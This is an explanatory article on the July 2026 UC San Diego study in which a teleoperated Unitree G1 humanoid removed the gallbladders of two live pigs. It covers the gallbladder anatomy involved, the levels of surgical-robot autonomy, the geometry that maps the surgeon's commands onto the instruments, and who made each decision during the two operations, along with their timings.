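# Teleoperation and autonomy in the July 2026 humanoid pig surgeries

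## Gallbladder removal, surgical robots and what autonomy means

In July 2026 engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that they had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs with a humanoid robot, a general-purpose machine with a head, a torso and two arms. The robot was teleoperated: a surgeon at a console moved two hand controls, and the robot, standing at the operating table, reproduced those movements with keyhole instruments made for human hands (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*). Autonomy means that the robot's software, rather than a surgeon, chooses the instrument movements for a small task, a step or a whole operation.

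News coverage blurred the distinction between teleoperation and autonomy. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) describes the robots as performing the surgery. The headline of The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* does the same, though the article explains that surgeons controlled every movement from the console. An operation involves several kinds of decisions, and a person can make some while software makes others.

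### The operation, step by step

The gallbladder is a pouch on the underside of the liver that stores bile. Removing it is called cholecystectomy. Surgeons usually do this laparoscopically, with a camera and long instruments inserted through small openings in the abdomen.

Most of the difficulty in removing a gallbladder comes from the ducts and arteries around it. Bile leaves the liver through the common hepatic duct. The cystic duct connects the gallbladder to this duct, which below the junction is called the common bile duct and runs on to the intestine. The cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct and the cystic artery and leave everything else intact. The artery normally lies inside the hepatocystic triangle, a small area whose three sides are the liver's edge, the common hepatic duct and the cystic duct. The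 layout varies a good deal. According to StatPearls (2026), a reference work for clinicians, the cystic artery branches from the right hepatic artery in about 90% of people, and the rest have some other arrangement.

The surgeon first enters the abdomen, commonly at the navel, and inflates it with carbon dioxide to make room. The surgeon then inserts four tubes, called trocars, through the abdominal wall, one for the camera and three for instruments. Every instrument has to pivot where it passes through the wall, because sideways force there would tear the wall.

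The next step is retraction, which means holding tissue out of the way. One grasper takes the top of the gallbladder and pushes it up over the liver towards the patient's right shoulder. A second pulls the neck outwards and down, and together they stretch the hepatocystic triangle open. In their step-by-step account, *How do I do it*, the St. Louis surgeons Majumder, Altieri and Brunt (2020) leave the first grasper to the assistant, who can mostly hold it still.

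Then the surgeon dissects the triangle. They cut the thin membrane along both sides of the gallbladder, then clear away fat and fibrous tissue, partly by pushing and spreading it and partly with an electrically heated instrument. Majumder and colleagues warn against using heat near the first part of the intestine, which sometimes sticks to the gallbladder.

The dissection is finished when the surgeon has what the profession calls the critical view of safety. It has three conditions:

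- The hepatocystic triangle is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
- The lower third of the gallbladder has come away from the liver, so that the surface behind it is visible.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

If all three hold, the two structures should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. Majumder and colleagues recommend stopping here so that the surgeon and the assistant can both confirm the view before anyone clips or cuts.

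Clipping is brief. Majumder and colleagues put two metal clips on the side of the artery that stays in the body and one on the side that leaves with the gallbladder, then cut between them. They clip and cut the cystic duct in much the same way. Before cutting it, they routinely inject dye into it and X-ray the whole duct system, which most surgeons do only when they have a particular reason.

The surgeon then peels the gallbladder off the liver with a heated hook, staying in the thin layer between the two organs. If the hook strays into the liver, the patient may bleed or leak bile from a small duct. If it strays into the gallbladder, bile and stones spill out, which makes the work harder but should do no lasting harm provided the surgeon collects them. Finally, the surgeon puts the gallbladder in a bag and removes it through the largest opening.

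### Where the serious harm comes from

Complications occur in roughly 6–8% of gallbladder removals, according to Majumder and colleagues, and most, such as bleeding, infection and bile leaks, are treatable. Surgeons most fear injury to the main bile ducts, which can turn a day-case operation into a series of further procedures and raises the risk of death. Majumder and colleagues estimate that this injury occurs in 0.2–0.4% of cases and think it has become less frequent. StatPearls gives a rate of about 0.6%, with about 0.13% of patients needing reconstructive surgery, and reports no significant decline in thirty years.

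Gupta, in *How to achieve the critical view of safety for safe laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, identifies misperception of the anatomy as the most common mechanism of bile duct injury. For example, the surgeon may mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct, then clip and cut it competently. A robot that can place a clip to within a fraction of a millimetre would not prevent this error, because the dangerous decision is which tube to clip, and it is made before the clip applier moves.

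### How a teleoperated surgical robot works

Surgeons were using robots for this operation long before the humanoid. The best-known machine, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, consists mainly of a bedside cart and a console. The cart has several mechanical arms that hold the camera and the instruments. The surgeon sits at the console some distance away, sees the inside of the abdomen in three dimensions, and holds a pair of controls. Hannover Medical School's *The control panel* describes how the surgeon grips each handle with three fingers and keeps both forearms on a rest. When the surgeon turns a wrist or pinches the fingers, the instrument tip turns or closes.

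The machine does alter the surgeon's movements by filtering out hand tremor, and it can scale them down so that a large hand motion becomes a small instrument motion. But the surgeon still determines where the instrument's tip goes, and the instruments stop when the surgeon's hands stop. "Robots don't perform surgery," according to *About da Vinci Systems*, published by the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, goes further in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, describing the device as "not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control".

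### Six levels of autonomy

That definition would not allow for degrees of autonomy, and some machines already do more than copy a surgeon's hand movements. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) adapted an idea from self-driving cars and proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. The table gives their definitions with one surgical example each. The Level 1 example comes from *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017), whose first author, Michael Yip, later became a senior author of the San Diego study. The Level 3 example comes from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024).

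| Level | Who does what | Surgical example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A teleoperated robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1, robot assistance | The person has continuous control; the robot guides or restrains | The Mako arm, which stops the surgeon's bone-cutting tool at a preset boundary |
| 2, task autonomy | The person starts a specific task; the robot carries it out | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it |
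| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the person selects or approves one | TSolution One, which plans the cutting for a patient's own knee or hip and mills the bone while the surgeon watches |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon (an analogy, not a product) |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no person | A robotic surgeon capable of everything a general surgeon does |

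In 2017, Yang and colleagues described Level 5, the top of their autonomy scale, as science fiction. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, a review from July 2026, still uses their scale and reports that nobody has reached Level 5.

Most surgical robots in hospitals have little autonomy. Lee and colleagues identified 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The Level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. According to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), engineers have automated selected subtasks in soft-tissue surgery, such as suturing, clipping and cutting, but this work has largely stayed in research laboratories.

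Authors apply the level numbers differently. Lee and colleagues' scale begins at 1, so the da Vinci is at Level 1 on their scale but Level 0 by Yang and colleagues' definition. Lee and colleagues put bone milling at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article on operating-room technology, puts both bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4. The Level 4 label is hard to reconcile with the original scale, because a laser that follows a programme set by the surgeon makes no medical decisions, even though no hand guides it.

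### Goals, movements and joint angles

The trouble is that a single number has to stand for several decisions at once. Three of them are worth separating.

Removing a strand of tissue from the hepatocystic triangle with a surgical robot involves two choices and a calculation. A person or machine must first choose the goal by deciding that the strand is fat and can be removed, which takes anatomical judgement. They must then choose how the instrument tip will move to the strand, grip it and pull it, including the direction and distance of the pull. The calculation determines how much each joint of the robot's arm must bend at each moment for the tip to follow that path. This is geometry and requires no judgement about the patient once the tip's position is fixed, although an error can still put the tip in the wrong place.

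In ordinary teleoperation, a person makes the first two choices and software does the geometry. Yip and Das observe that one could call the software's part a form of automation, since the mapping from joints to tool is complicated and the surgeon never sees it. It is not autonomy in the sense used here, because the software has no influence over where the tip should go. The San Diego humanoid worked the same way. Liang and colleagues' software took the tip position and orientation the surgeon commanded and solved for an arm posture that would produce them.

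With the Level 2 suturing robot, the surgeon chooses where the stitches go and the software chooses the movements that put them there. At Level 4, the software would also choose goals, so a gallbladder robot would decide for itself which tube was the cystic duct. Bile duct injuries often happen because surgeons mistake another duct for the cystic duct, so going from Level 2 to Level 4 is a much larger step than going from Level 0 to Level 2, though the numbering makes them look the same size.

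IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical equipment, makes a related division. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises its four functions as generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. Either the person or the machine can perform each function. Monitoring is a useful addition because somebody has to notice when a movement is going wrong. The robot proposed in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) plans and performs small, bounded movements and monitors the tissue, while the surgeon selects the task and can override the robot at any moment. This kind of arrangement, in which software moves the instruments but a person makes some of the decisions and can take over, is called shared autonomy.

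### Policies, demonstrations and imitation learning

A **policy** is a program that turns what the robot observes into its next movements. It receives the current camera image, often with the positions of the instruments, and outputs a short stretch of motion, then repeats with a new image. The policy is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Bone-milling robots don't need a policy because bone keeps its shape, so software can compute the whole cutting path beforehand from a scan. Fat and liver stretch and slide when an instrument touches them, so a path computed in advance soon stops matching the tissue. In 2025, a robot at Johns Hopkins University used neural-network policies to clip and cut the gallbladder's duct and artery, though only on organs from dead pigs, ZME Science reported.

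The examples are **demonstrations**, recordings of a person doing the task in which each image is paired with the movement the person made at that moment. Ordinary surgical video shows instruments moving but lacks kinematic data, which are measurements of the instruments' positions, their orientations and how far their jaws are open. A teleoperated robot already has to measure the surgeon's hand movements to reproduce them, so ordinary use can also produce demonstrations if the robot's maker and the hospital allow the recording. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says researchers have had little of this material because of privacy rules and proprietary machines.

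**Imitation learning** trains a policy to reproduce the movements in demonstrations. The training software gives the network an image from a recording, compares the movement it outputs with the one the person made, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference, repeating this across all the recordings. Nobody has to write down what good dissection consists of. However, a demonstration contains the surgeon's movements and view without the reasoning by which the surgeon ruled out the common bile duct. A policy may still learn how clip placement depends on anatomy if the recordings cover enough different anatomies. It may learn only to put the clip where clips usually went if it trains on a small set of similar cases.

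## How the surgeon's hand movements reached the instrument tip

Motors drive every joint of a da Vinci instrument, while the San Diego humanoid held instruments without motors, made for a person's hand. The surgeon still chose where the tip should go, but the robot had to move the handle outside the pig to bring the tip there, which takes more calculation than ordinary teleoperation.

### The robot, the console and the tools

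The robot was a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, which lists its height as 1.32 metres, its weight as about 35 kilograms and its starting price as $16,000. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* gives the robot, which the team nicknamed Surgie, a height of 5 feet (1.52 metres) and a weight of 60 pounds (27 kilograms). Unitree's figures are probably more accurate. Either way, the robot is far lighter than a specialised surgical system, which the university says weighs about 1,800 pounds.

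The $16,000 model has five joints in each arm, which would not have been enough. Placing a hand takes six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation, and an arm with five joints cannot reach every combination. The team almost certainly used the more expensive G1 EDU, which Unitree offers with two extra wrist joints and lists as the only version owners can program. Seven joints are one more than needed, so the elbow can swing up or down while the hand stays still.

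Unitree also lists an arm span of about 0.45 metres, but this looks more like the length of one arm, because the robot's body is also 0.45 metres wide. The San Diego team compared the figure with the 1.6 to 1.8 metres of an adult's outstretched arms. On either reading, the robot's reach is short by human standards.

The surgeon's side of the system was mostly da Vinci hardware. The console stood beside the operating table, according to The Next Web. It had two hand controllers from the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a set of da Vinci hardware that laboratories can program themselves. Each controller is a jointed arm with a pinch grip at the end, and sensors in its joints measure the position and orientation of the surgeon's fingers. A foot pedal could disconnect the controllers from the robot. The surgeon wore a video headset that showed each eye a separate picture from a two-camera laparoscope.

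The surgeries used instruments from ArtiSential, a range made by the South Korean company LivsMed. An ordinary laparoscopic grasper is a straight rod with jaws on the end. ArtiSential instruments add a wrist just behind the jaws, and a purely mechanical linkage makes it follow the user's own wrist. According to the FDA (2023) clearance summary for the range's bipolar instruments, which heat tissue by passing current between the jaws, moving the grip up, down, left or right bends the jaws by 80 degrees or more. Turning the grip spins the jaws through a full circle, and a ring on the grip opens and closes them.

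These tools imitate the dexterity of a da Vinci instrument, but people find them hard to use. *LapSurgie* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the same laboratory's paper on an earlier bench version of the system, reports that the wrist movements take extensive training to master by hand. Surgeons using the humanoid don't need that training, because they move a da Vinci controller and the robot makes the wrist movements.

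The team built identical mounts for the robot's two hands. Each mount gripped an instrument's handle while leaving it free to bend. In the bench version, the same design held two types of unmodified ArtiSential grasper. A small servomotor (a motor that turns to a commanded angle and stays there) drove a pair of mechanical fingers in the instrument's finger holes, closing the jaws when the surgeon pinched the controller. The range was 0 to 60 degrees on the bench and 0 to 45 degrees in the system the team used on the pigs.

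Not every tool worked with the mount. The San Diego team had no clip applier that its robot could use, so a person had to place the clips, although Jones and Szoka list a clip applier among the ArtiSential instruments in a note for an American society of laparoscopic surgeons. Engineering students at UC San Diego have been developing a wrist-mounted adapter that would let the robot drive standard da Vinci instruments, which would make the handle and most of the geometry described below unnecessary.

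The team does not report in its Methods which instrument went through which trocar. Each pig had three 5-millimetre trocars and one 12-millimetre trocar. The bipolar forceps the team names have an 8-millimetre shaft, so they could have fit only through the 12-millimetre one. Innolitics, which catalogues FDA clearances, lists an ArtiSential hook and spatula with either 5- or 8-millimetre shafts, so the robot's other hand may have held one of those.

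### A pivot that software has to supply

A laparoscopic instrument works as a lever that pivots at the trocar, a point engineers call the remote centre of motion. The linkage of a da Vinci arm can swing the instrument only about one point, which staff line up with the trocar before they start. A surgeon doing keyhole surgery by hand keeps the pivot in place by sight and feel. The G1's arm has no mechanical constraint to keep the pivot in place, and the robot lacks a surgeon's feel for the task, so its software needs the incision's coordinates and has to calculate every movement around that point.

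The team's formula for the position of the tip is

$$x_t = x_s + \frac{l_1}{l_0}\,(x_c - x_s)$$

where $x_t$ is the tip, $x_s$ is the top of the shaft, where it meets the handle, and $x_c$ is the trocar. The distance from the top of the shaft to the trocar is $l_0$, and the distance from the top of the shaft to the tip is $l_1$. In words, the tip lies on the straight line from the top of the shaft through the trocar, a full shaft's length along. (Strictly this is the point where the jaws begin to bend, since bent jaws leave the line.)

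Suppose the shaft is 400 millimetres long, with 250 outside the body and 150 inside. Then $l_1/l_0$ is 1.6. If the robot moves the top of the shaft 10 millimetres to the right, the tip moves 6 millimetres to the left, because $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$. With 240 millimetres inside, the ratio rises to 2.5, and the same movement at the top moves the tip 15 millimetres to the left. People learning to operate by hand have to get used to both the reversed direction and the way the size of the movement changes with depth.

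The formula also depends heavily on $x_c$. To measure it, the team attached small boards to the ports before the operation. Each board carried ArUco markers, which are printed black-and-white squares with distinct patterns, and the robot's head camera photographed them. The software has the true size of each square, so it can calculate the square's distance and direction from the camera using its size and slant in the picture. It then uses the camera's known position on the robot to convert the result into coordinates the arms can use.

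This was fairly easy on the bench, where Liang and colleagues put their markers on a rigid training board, inside a box whose holes stayed still. During the operations, the pig's abdominal wall moved as it breathed, and the team found that the robot's base also drifted slightly.

With the numbers above, if the measured trocar position jumped 5 millimetres to the right while the trocar itself stayed still, the software would shift the top of the shaft about 13 millimetres to the right to keep the tip where the surgeon put it. The real tip would swing 8 millimetres to the left, a long way in the hepatocystic triangle, even though the surgeon's hands were still. The team therefore smoothed the estimated positions over time with a filter, and paused to recalibrate when the drift became large. The paper's Methods section does not specify the filter or how the software updated the estimate between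 calibrations.

A steady error in the stored coordinates of the hole does less damage than a sudden jump. When the coordinates are slightly off, the abdominal wall pushes the shaft sideways, and the instrument's hinges turn freely enough for the shaft to keep passing through the real hole. The tip is then not where the software calculates it to be, but the surgeon steers by watching the tip in the image and can correct for the difference without knowing the coordinates.

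### From the surgeon's hand to the robot's wrist

If the surgeon moves the right hand 12 millimetres to the left without rotating it, the controller's sensors register the new position and the software converts it into a target for the instrument tip.

It does this by passing on changes rather than absolute positions. The pig study mentions the clutch pedal without giving its mathematics, but the laboratory had spelled out the principle for its first Surgie system, which used the same model of robot with different hands and different hand trackers. Atar, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoids in Hospitals*, give the rule for position as

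$$p_{\text{robot}}(t) = p_{\text{robot, saved}} + \big(p_{\text{hand}}(t) - p_{\text{hand, saved}}\big)$$

with a matching rule for rotation. When the operator uses the clutch, the software saves one pose for the hand and one for the robot (a pose is a position together with an orientation). From then on it adds only what the hand has done since. A surgeon whose hand has reached the edge of the controller's range can press the pedal, bring the hand back to a comfortable place and carry on, and the instrument stays put in the meantime.

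Liang and colleagues describe the mapping in the bench version as scaled, like a da Vinci's, but do not give the ratio. If the ratio were one half, the surgeon's 12-millimetre hand movement would set a target 6 millimetres to the left of the tip's starting position, with the jaws pointing the same way as before.

By the lever formula, the top of the shaft now has to go 10 millimetres to the right. That would be nearly the whole story for a rigid stick, but the jaws on this one bend when the handle tilts. Two hinges at right angles to each other, a short distance $l_{12}$ apart, connect the grip to the shaft. The software needs the angle at each. For the first, it uses the triangle between the hinge next to the grip ($x_g$), the hinge next to the shaft ($x_s$) and the trocar. All three sides are available, so the law of cosines gives the angle at the shaft:

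$$\theta_1 = \arccos\left(\frac{l_{12}^2 + l_0^2 - \lVert x_c - x_g\rVert^2}{2\,l_{12}\,l_0}\right)$$

The second angle, $\theta_2$, comes from comparing the line between the two hinges with the direction of the grip. The gearing inside the tool then doubles both, so the jaws bend by

$$\theta_3 = k\theta_1, \qquad \theta_4 = k\theta_2, \qquad k = 2.$$

Tilting the grip 20 degrees from the shaft bends the jaws 40 degrees. The team sets each hinge's mechanical limit at 45 degrees, which lets the jaws bend 90 degrees and is consistent with the FDA's figure of 80 or more.

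To find which way the jaws face in space, the software starts from the orientation of the grip, undoes the two hinge angles to get the orientation of the shaft, and then applies the two doubled angles at the far end:

$$R_t = R_g\,R(-\theta_2)\,R(-\theta_1)\,R(\theta_3)\,R(\theta_4)$$

Each $R$ is a rotation, and the angles carry signs to show which way the hinge has turned.

Moving the top of the shaft 10 millimetres to the right tilts the shaft by about 2.3 degrees. If the grip kept its own direction, the hinge angle would change by 2.3 degrees and the jaws would bend by 4.6 degrees relative to the shaft, leaving them 2.3 degrees away from the direction the surgeon set. To prevent that, the robot has to tilt the grip by a little over one degree as it moves its hand sideways, and the correct tilt depends on how deep the instrument is.

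All these equations run from the grip to the tip. The surgeon's command runs the other way: it specifies the tip, and the robot needs the grip. The team solves the reversed problem by numerical search. The program takes a trial pose for the grip, calculates where the tip would be, measures the mismatch and adjusts the trial pose to reduce it. The mismatch is a list of numbers called a residual:

$$r = \begin{bmatrix} w_t\,(x_t - x_t^{\text{target}}) \\ \log\!\big(R_t^{\top} R_t^{\text{target}}\big) \\ w_a \max(0,\ |\theta_1| - 45^\circ) \\ w_a \max(0,\ |\theta_2| - 45^\circ) \end{bmatrix}$$

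The top line is the distance between the calculated tip and the target, in three directions. The next line is the rotation still needed to turn the jaws to the commanded direction, which the logarithm converts from a matrix into three numbers. The last two lines are penalties, which are zero while each hinge stays within 45 degrees and grow when one exceeds that limit. The weights $w_t$ and $w_a$ set how much position errors and hinge violations count relative to direction errors. The program then looks for the grip pose that minimizes the residual, using Trust Region Reflective, a standard method that improves its guess in steps of limited size.

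The grip pose has six unknowns. As long as the hinges are within their limits, the penalties drop out, leaving six numbers that the search tries to bring to zero. The surgeon supplies six numbers and the program finds the six grip-pose values that correspond to them, so it has no freedom to choose between positions of the tip.

The mount holds the grip rigidly, so software can apply a fixed offset to convert the grip's pose into the pose of the robot's wrist. It then calculates the arm's joint angles, a step called inverse kinematics, and the motors move the joints to those angles. Commands travel between the console and the robot over a network running ROS 2, a widely used set of programs for passing messages between the parts of a robot. The tip moves 6 millimetres to the left, the laparoscope films it, and the surgeon sees the result in the headset and makes the next movement. These steps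 take time, so the surgeon has to allow for the delay.

The Methods mention no force feedback to the hand controllers. If there was none, the surgeon would have had to watch how the tissue stretched to judge how hard an instrument was pulling.

### Which parts made choices

The table sorts the parts of the system by the distinction between choosing a goal, choosing a movement and carrying one out.

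| Component | Input | Output | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clutch and scaling | The surgeon's hand movement | A target pose for the tip | Executes |
| Marker detection and filter | Camera images of printed squares | Coordinates of the trocars | Measures; chooses no goal or movement |
| Tip solver | Target pose, trocar coordinates | A pose for the instrument's grip | Executes, with a compromise at the 45-degree limits |
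| Arm inverse kinematics | A pose for the robot's wrist | Joint angles | Executes, but settles where the elbow goes |
| Jaw servomotor | The surgeon's pinch | Jaw opening | Executes |
| Legs and balance | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |

None of the known parts could choose a surgical goal. The solver receives only the surgeon's command and the position of a hole. The Methods describe no input about the liver, gallbladder or ducts, so a command to pull on the common bile duct would produce the same arithmetic as a command to pull on fat. The Methods also describe no learned policy between the hand controllers and the jaws. The equations come from measurements of the tool, and the system needed no demonstrations.

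The software comes closest to making a choice about the tip when a hinge reaches its 45-degree limit. If the surgeon twists the controller so far that the jaws would have to bend 100 degrees from the shaft, a hinge would need to bend 50 degrees, five more than the limit allows. No grip pose can then satisfy the whole residual, so the search returns a compromise, and the tip's pose differs slightly from the one the surgeon commanded. Engineers settled how the search compromises by picking the weights in advance, so this is a weak example of autonomy. The compromise could still matter to a patient, because a tip that slides sideways to make up the angle could touch something it shouldn't. Jaws that only stop short of the commanded angle would be a nuisance. Which of these happens depends on the weights, and the Methods do not give their values.

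The surgeon sees only the inside of the abdomen and gives no command for the robot's elbow. Because the arm has seven joints, many postures put the wrist in the same place, and the software chooses one. This choice affects whether the robot bumps into the person standing next to it, but not where the instrument goes. The team does not explain in its Methods how the software chooses a posture.

The laboratory's first system relied more on software than this one. It had to pick up many kinds of medical tool with robotic hands. Cameras tracked the operator's fingers, and the software selected the closest match from a set of stored grips instead of copying the fingers exactly. Atar and colleagues also built an impedance controller, which lets the arm give way when it meets resistance, so that an operator could place an ultrasound probe and let the robot control the pressure. For jobs such as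 squeezing an air bag with both hands, a virtual spring linked the left arm to the right. All three features were designed to let the robot's movement differ from the operator's. The pig study's Methods section describes none of these features for the instruments. The instruments were on fixed mounts, so the software did not need to choose a grip, and the surgeon controlled the two hands separately.

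The instrument control was therefore Level 0 by Yang and colleagues' definitions. The extra calculation substituted for a mechanical pivot and a set of motors that the humanoid lacked. Other engineers can check this description against the team's software, which Liang (2025) released in December 2025 as *Laparoscopic Humanoid Code*, under a licence that allows anyone to reuse it with credit.

The biggest gap in the published Methods is that they do not explain whether the G1 was actively balancing during the operations, standing with its joints locked, or resting part of its weight on something. The team put the robot in a harness as a precaution and reports that the system did not need one to function. The drift of the base suggests that it was not bolted down. If a balance controller was running, it may well have been a trained neural network, since engineers now often use these to make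 humanoids stand and walk. Such a network would have had no part in the surgery itself, but any sway of the body could have reached the instruments through the shoulders and arms. In the example above, a sway that carried the handle 10 millimetres sideways would move the tip 6 millimetres the other way unless the arm compensated.

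## The two pig operations and who made each decision

In both pig operations, a surgeon's hand movements controlled where the instrument tips went. People also made the other decisions involved in removing a gallbladder, such as where to put the ports, where to point the camera, when the anatomy was clear enough to clip, and what to do about a bleeding liver. They did some of the steps without the robot.

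### Before the robot came to the table

The operations took place at UC San Diego's surgical simulation centre, which has fully equipped operating rooms. A veterinarian anaesthetised and monitored the pigs, and the centre's staff prepared and draped them. Senior surgeons and clinical fellows (doctors training in a specialty) then opened the abdomen and placed the four ports by hand, in the layout they use for ordinary robotic gallbladder removals.

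The team then brought the robot to the bedside. Surgeons and engineers had to adjust its position several times before the instruments lined up with the ports and the arms could reach far enough. The G1's small size made this harder. Michael Yip told Oitzman (2026), in *Beyond da Vinci*, that a person operating with manual tools often has to reach over the patient's body and around anyone standing alongside, and that the G1's arms don't move far enough to do that easily. The team also pulled gloves over the robot's arms to keep the area sterile, but this would not be good enough for a human patient.

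Two people ran each operation, one at the console and one at the bedside. The same senior surgeon worked the console both times. The bedside assistant was either another senior surgeon or a clinical fellow experienced in keyhole surgery.

### Dissection

The console surgeon moved the robot's two instruments. The assistant, presumably following the surgeon's instructions, controlled the camera by hand, held tissue taut and out of the way, cleaned the lens and adjusted the instruments. The surgeon had less control than with a da Vinci. According to ScienceAlert's *World First Humanoid Robots Perform Surgery on Live Animals*, a da Vinci surgeon guides three or four arms from the console, including one that holds the camera.

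The surgeon used the robot to clear the hepatocystic triangle until the critical view of safety appeared, which the team reports confirming in both pigs. The team does not say whether the assistant checked the view independently, a step Majumder and colleagues recommend for human patients. It describes no software that could recognise a duct or an artery, so confirming the view was entirely a human judgement.

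### Who clipped and who cut

The robot had little or no part in the next step, clipping the cystic duct and closing off the cystic artery. No clip applier fitted the robot, so a person did both by ordinary laparoscopy. The team took one of the robot's arms out of the way to make room and left the rest in place, which saved setting the robot up again afterwards.

The team does not say who placed the clips. It was probably the bedside assistant, who had the right training and was already standing at the table.

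It is less clear who cut the duct and the artery, because the team describes closing both but never mentions the cuts, which are needed to remove the gallbladder. The person who placed the clips most likely made the cuts too, with ordinary laparoscopic scissors, because surgeons usually cut straight after clipping and this person's instruments were already at the port. The console surgeon could also have made them through the robot, but in either case a person chose where to cut.

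The team counts both operations as completed robotically, because neither needed conversion, which means giving up on the robot and finishing by conventional keyhole or open surgery. It had set three grounds for conversion in advance:

- The pig's circulation became unstable.
- The surgeon could not see well enough, or lacked the room, to continue safely.
- The robot's technical limits prevented a safe finish.

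Clipping by hand did not count as a conversion, presumably because the team knew beforehand that it would be necessary. That rule is reasonable for a feasibility study, but it means that an operation "completed robotically" includes one step of conventional surgery. Mistakes in that step are also the most serious, since surgeons can't undo a cut through the wrong duct.

### Peeling off the gallbladder, and what went wrong

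After the clipping, the surgeon went back to working through the robot and peeled the gallbladder off the liver. This was the longest part of both operations.

The team reports no major complications in the first pig, which doesn't rule out minor ones. In the second pig, some bile spilled and the liver bled where the gallbladder had been attached. The team controlled both with suction and an electrically heated instrument. The team calls the spillage minor, and ScienceAlert calls the bleeding minor.

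Bile spills and liver bleeding happen with every kind of surgical equipment, and the team does not say whether the robot's delay or limited reach contributed to them here. The team also does not report the pigs' condition after surgery, so its account does not cover complications that take days to appear, such as a slow bile leak.

### How long the operations took

The team timed the operations in four segments and counted the interruptions. Times are in minutes and seconds. The row of sums is calculated from the team's figures.

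| | First operation | Second operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active console time | 56:15 | 31:59 |
| Robot start to first dissection | 4:31 | 2:12 |
| First dissection to critical view | 15:42 | 6:19 |
| Critical view to last clip | 4:04 | 3:19 |
| Peeling the gallbladder off the liver | 31:58 | 23:08 |
| *Sum of the four segments* | *56:15* | *34:58* |
| Robot deployments | 8 | 4 |
| Pauses longer than 3 minutes | 2 | 3 |
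| Pauses shorter than 1 minute | 7 | 4 |

The four segments add up exactly to the active console time in the first operation, but exceed it by 2 minutes 59 seconds in the second.

The discrepancy doesn't seem to come from leaving the clipping, which the surgeon did not do through the robot, out of the second total. That would give 31:39, which is 20 seconds less than the printed total, and the first total clearly includes the clipping. The team may have mistyped one of the times, or the surgeon may have stopped for about three minutes and the team subtracted the stop from the total but not from the segment. The team's column of changes between the two operations doesn't show which explanation is right, because it agrees with both the printed total and the printed segments. The discrepancy makes little difference to the comparison. The second operation took 43% less console time than the first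 using the printed total, and 38% less using the sum of the segments.

The clipping is a bigger problem for interpreting these numbers. The team defines active console time as time when the surgeon was directly manipulating instruments through the robot, but the first total includes four minutes in which somebody else was clipping by hand. The surgeon may have been holding tissue with the robot's other arm, so those minutes were not necessarily idle. Without the clipping, the robot's share was about 52 minutes in the first operation and 29 to 32 minutes in the second. The clipping time also can't be evidence of the system's precise instrument control, because the robot didn't place the clips, but the team includes clipping among the quick steps it cites as a sign of that control.

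Dissection improved the most, and the time to reach the critical view fell by 60%. The same surgeon did both operations, so practice is a likely reason. The engineers also had to deploy the robot half as often, and one of the people involved thought the system worked better the second time. The second pig could equally have been easier to operate on. Two operations are too few to tell how much each of these contributed.

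None of the times measures how long a pig spent on the operating table. The team counted a "deployment" each time it recalibrated the robot or moved it relative to the ports, and says this typically took at least three minutes. If the first deployment in each operation was the initial setup, the first operation had seven redeployments but only two long pauses, while the second had three of each. In the first operation, either the team did several redeployments during one pause, or some took between one and three minutes and so fell into neither category of pause.

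The team does not give a total duration for either operation. UC San Diego acknowledges that the recalibrations made both take much longer than they would have with an existing surgical robot. Shanglei Liu, a surgeon and one of the study's senior authors, pointed out in the same article that the first robotic laparoscopic operation took six hours and that such operations now take 30 minutes. The second pig's time of 31:59 leaves out the setup and the long pauses, so it is not comparable to those 30 minutes.

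### What the people who used it thought

Four people filled in a survey after the operations. One had worked on the setup, two had assisted at the bedside and one had operated from the console. They rated the system's overall readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5 on average.

The other scores come from one or two people each, so they are closer to individual opinions than to measurements. The console surgeon rated the controls 4 out of 5 for intuitiveness and the instruments 3 for how faithfully they reproduced hand movements. Setup and port placement got the highest effectiveness score, a 4, while bedside assistance and operating from the console each got a 3.

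The respondents described smooth dissection as long as the robot stayed within its limits, but those limits came up often. The arms had too little range and strength, so the team had to keep repositioning the robot, and the surgeon had to be more watchful than usual even though a gallbladder removal takes place in a small area. The robot also overheated occasionally. Respondents saw the interruptions as a major limitation that the engineers would have to fix before anyone used the system on a person.

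Liu told ScienceAlert that the experience resembled the early days of modern robotic surgery, with colliding instruments, signal delay and a "need for constant repositioning". Liu also said the project went from conception to live surgery in nine months.

### One humanoid or two?

The university and the research team disagree about the second operation. UC San Diego says in its announcement that a humanoid and a human assistant did one operation and two humanoids side by side did the other. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) repeats this, as do ABC News and The Next Web.

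Liang and colleagues instead report that a second humanoid briefly held the camera and pulled tissue aside in the first operation, and that a human assistant did most of the bedside work in both.

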